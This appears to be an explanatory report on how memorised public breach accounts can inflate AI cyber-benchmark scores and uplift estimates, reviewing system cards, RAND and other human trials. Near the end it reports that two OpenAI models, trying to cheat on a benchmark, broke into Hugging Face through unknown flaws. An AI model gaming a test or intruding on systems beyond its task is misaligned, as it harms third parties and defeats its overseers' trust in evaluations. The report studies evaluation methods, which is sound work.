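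Other evaluators use judgement to estimate uplift from scores. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* tested the model on the company's own private challenges and concluded that it would give "limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". Private challenges make contamination less likely, but Irregular describes no comparison with human operators, so its conclusion depends on its experience of what such people need.

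Developers report their own tests of new models in documents called system cards. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges it was given on all ten tries. Anthropic considers the benchmark no longer informative because the model has reached the maximum score. The card's cyber section doesn't discuss whether the model remembered the published solutions.

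Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do raise the problem in a companion article, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They write that tests on known flaws make it hard to tell new abilities from cases where "the model simply remembered the solution". This was a large part of why they had the model search for unreported flaws. They also make the informal claim about uplift that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. There was no comparison group, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

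One of Anthropic's quantitative tests largely avoids contamination. Mythos Preview had to write exploits for flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had recently found in Firefox 147. The flaws were so new that Mythos Preview had probably not seen an exploit for them in training. It produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws.

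That protection is temporary. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes the Firefox test, ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its main cyber results. Developers have since fixed the flaws these tests use, and newer models' training data may include accounts of them.

### How much recall can add to a score

A simple model shows what inflation depends on. Let g be the model's success rate without recall, c the share of tasks whose published account it met in training, and m the chance that recall rescues a task it would otherwise fail. Then:

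inflation = c × m × (1 − g)

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 rebuilt breaches and g is 0.30, so the model would fail 70 of them without recall. If c is 0.8, the model's training data includes accounts of 56 of those 70. If m is 0.1, recall lets the model solve a tenth of those 56, which adds 5.6 percentage points to the score.

With c and m unchanged, inflation shrinks as the model gets better:

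| Success without recall (g) | Inflation | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 points | 35.6% |
| 60% | 3.2 points | 63.2% |
| 90% | 0.8 points | 90.8% |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 99.1% |

Recall can raise the score only on tasks the model would otherwise fail, so inflation can never exceed 1 − g. But evaluators see only the observed score, and a high score does not prove that g is high. A model with a g of 0.30 would also score 100% if it had been trained on every account and could always use what it recalled. Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench does not rule this out. Its success on all 12 smart-contract thefts that happened after its training cutoff is much better evidence of skill.

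The formula treats m as fixed, which is probably its weakest assumption. A stronger model may have memorized more, and can do more with a partly memorized exploit. If m rose from 0.1 to 0.3 while g rose from 0.30 to 0.60, inflation would grow from 5.6 to 9.6 points before eventually shrinking.

It also assumes that exposure is unrelated to difficulty. This matters less in the example, because the model would otherwise fail at least 50 and at most 70 of the 80 documented breaches, so inflation must be between 5 and 7 points.

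The formula also doesn't account for cases where recall hurts the model's performance, such as when the remembered account doesn't match the replica. If the model gets several attempts at each task, g has to be the chance of at least one success, which leaves less room for recall to inflate the score.

Researchers know least about m. Opus 4.7 scored 15 points lower at finding the flaws behind newer smart-contract thefts than behind older ones. If recall caused the entire drop, and the model had seen an account of every older theft, m would be about 0.2 for that task. Nobody has measured m for breaking into a whole network.

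### Why uplift can be wrong by a different amount

In a trial of uplift, the people without the model may be able to read the postmortem too. The success rates below are invented.

| | No published account | Published account |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model, no web access | 10% | 10% |
| Without the model, web access | 10% | 18% |
| With the model | 34% | 40% |

For breaches that nobody has documented, the model provides 24 points of uplift. For documented breaches, the measured uplift is 30 points if the comparison group has no web access and 22 points if it does. Recall adds 6 points to the success rate with the model in both cases. Yet a researcher who wanted to know about undocumented breaches would overestimate the uplift by 6 points with an offline comparison group, and underestimate it by 2 points with an online one:

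error in uplift = gain from recall − the comparison group's gain from reading

Reading about an incident will often make up for only part of the gain from a model's recall. A person first has to find out which incident the test copies. If the evaluator has renamed the victim, searching for the new name will turn up nothing, while a model might still recognize the breach. The person must also turn a description into a working attack, which a novice may be unable to do. But people with the model can usually search the web too, so recall helps them less than it would help the model alone.

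Ratios change more than differences do. Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. In the example, uplift is 3.4 for undocumented breaches. For documented ones, it is 4.0 against the offline group but 2.2 against the online group. The choice of comparison group therefore changes the estimate far more than recall does.

### Trials with human attackers

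Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, ran the largest randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited 157 people, from novices to technical users, and gave half of them access to AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The participants attempted three attack chains, each covering a whole operation.

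Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, which the researchers interpret as AI helping them get started.

RAND's summary does not specify whether the comparison group could search the web or whether the challenges had published solutions, so the direction of any error is unclear. But nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so recall of published solutions can't have produced many successes there.

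RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

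This test used agents and no new human participants, so the difference from the earlier trial reflects both better models and a better tool. The test also had a leak, because one model built on progress that another had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could exploit a half-repaired system in the same way, but in a measurement of skill this counts as test-time lookup.

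*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger uplift among people with more experience. The study paired 40 penetration testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same company network, which had one zone open to the outside and three internal ones.

| | With the model | Without the model |
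|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The share of testers who got into the internal networks rose by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 70 if the groups are treated as independent. But there was only one network, so the result may depend heavily on its particular flaws.

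Yu and colleagues also checked the model for leaked information about the test. They gave it the scenario's name and entry address and asked six questions about details withheld from participants. It answered none correctly. This is reasonable evidence against a leak of the scenario itself, but the probe did not test the model on published flaws in products on the network, such as SeaCMS and JumpServer.

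The routes testers took are consistent with recall. Of the 13 who got inside with the model's help, 12 entered through the same application. Two of the three who got inside without the model went through a network gateway, which no AI-assisted tester managed to do. A model that had memorized a particular flaw in the application would keep directing testers there, but so would a model that was simply better at attacking that kind of application.

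Two other sources of evidence are weaker. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams in the NeuroGrid hacking competition finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. If the organisers wrote the challenges for the event, there were no public solutions yet. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or more determined. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single student, who had no hacking experience and used an AI agent on CTF challenges, so it can't measure uplift.

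None of these studies measured how much contamination changed the uplift. To do so, researchers would need to run the trial on both documented and undocumented breaches, with and without the model, and compare the two uplifts. If success rates were near 30%, detecting a 10-point difference between the uplifts would take about 660 attempts in each of the four groups, which is more than 2,600 people in total if each person makes one attempt.

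### Whether a remembered exploit should count

Evaluators disagree about whether to discount successes that come from recall when they estimate offensive uplift. Real attackers often use published flaws against unpatched systems, as they did at Equifax, and such an attack does the same harm whether a model remembered the exploit or worked it out.

Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. They used to depend on attack programs written by better programmers, but an agent can now write and run the programs for them. A model that has memorized many exploits is a real danger to a company with old software.

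Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can turn a new disclosure into a working exploit in hours, where this used to take weeks. That gives defenders much less time to install a patch, which is a reason to take known flaws seriously. But the model can't have memorized a flaw disclosed after its training, so this speed must come from reading the disclosure and writing good code, and it isn't evidence that recall is dangerous.

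The argument for discounting recall is that it predicts little about performance on unfamiliar targets. If a model succeeds because it remembers a route through Equifax's network, that is weak evidence of how it would do against a company whose network nobody has described, and even weaker evidence of whether it can find new flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, makes a related distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into an index on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. Companies that used the model to check their software reported far more flaws, but they may also have spent far more on looking.

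The index mixes public benchmarks, such as Cybench and CyberGym, with private ones from the UK AI Security Institute, Irregular and OpenAI. Epoch AI adjusts two benchmarks for tasks that are impossible or poorly described, but it does not adjust for contamination. Recall could therefore account for part of a model's position on the index.

Both sides are partly right because they are considering different claims. An evaluator can settle most of the dispute by stating the claim before choosing the test.

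| Claim about the model | Should recall count? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| It helps novices attack unpatched systems | Yes, for flaws and exploits | Known flaws in unfamiliar networks, compared with people who have web access and standard tools |
| It can break into a network that nobody has documented | Only for flaws in common products | A private or newly built network |
| It can find new flaws | No | Current software with no published account of the flaws |
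| It is more skilled than an older model | No | Incidents from after both training cutoffs |

The comparison group matters most for the claim about novices. Anyone can already download exploits for famous flaws, so a model that has memorized one gives little help to an attacker who knows what to look for, but it gives more to someone who would not have known which flaw to try.

### A real intrusion as a check on the scores

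If benchmark scores came mostly from recall, models should do much worse against real targets than their scores suggest. An accident in July 2026 tested this. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

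Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but the ability should not have surprised anyone. Benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that models could find flaws in real software and chain exploits together. The UK AI Security Institute had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, and Irregular that the model found unknown flaws in widely used software.

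The intrusion is strong evidence that these models had real skill. They couldn't have remembered unpublished flaws, so recall alone can't explain their high scores.

The episode is much weaker evidence that the scores were accurate. A single success could happen whether a benchmark overstates a model's ability by 20 points or not at all. Epoch AI also made the argument after the event, and failed intrusions seldom make the news. The tests most like the attack were private networks and searches for unknown flaws, where recall helps least, so the episode supports those tests more than it supports public benchmarks built from old incidents.

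It also does not measure uplift, because the models acted without a human attacker and with their safeguards switched off, and most people did not have access to models that strong. Epoch AI itself thought the strongest models had so far mainly helped defenders, because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted who could use them for this kind of work.

### Errors that make estimates too low

Contamination raises scores, but other flaws in the tests lower them, sometimes by more. According to Epoch AI, for example, ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities can lead to a full exploit in the standard set-up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which is 17% of all the tasks but about 27% of the possible ones if 65% are possible. In that case, impossible tasks lower its score by more than 9 points, compared with the 5.6 points that recall added in the worked example.

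Time and token limits have a similar effect. ExploitGym gives a model two hours per flaw, whereas the Equifax attackers had weeks. Anthropic describes outside testers' results for Mythos Preview as a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached its token limit. Scoring programs also make mistakes, and Anthropic found that its own had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong.

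Refusals particularly affect human trials. In RAND's trial, the model refused at least one request from half the participants with AI access, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards would have lost less time. Murray and colleagues instead assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, which overstates the danger from any model whose safeguards hold.

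Testing a model without a human partner can also hide uplift. When Yu and colleagues ran their agent alone, in a single attempt, it scored 76, which was higher than the average for testers who had its help. But it never reached an internal machine, and 13 of the 20 people working with the same model did. Several of them got further by telling it to abandon a target it was stuck on. An evaluator who had seen only the agent's solo run might have concluded that the model was no help in getting deeper into a network.

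The largest error may come from the age of the results. Almost nobody had completed the harder challenges when RAND's trial ended in January 2026. By the time RAND published the results in May, its researchers had seen publicly available agents solve all of those challenges.
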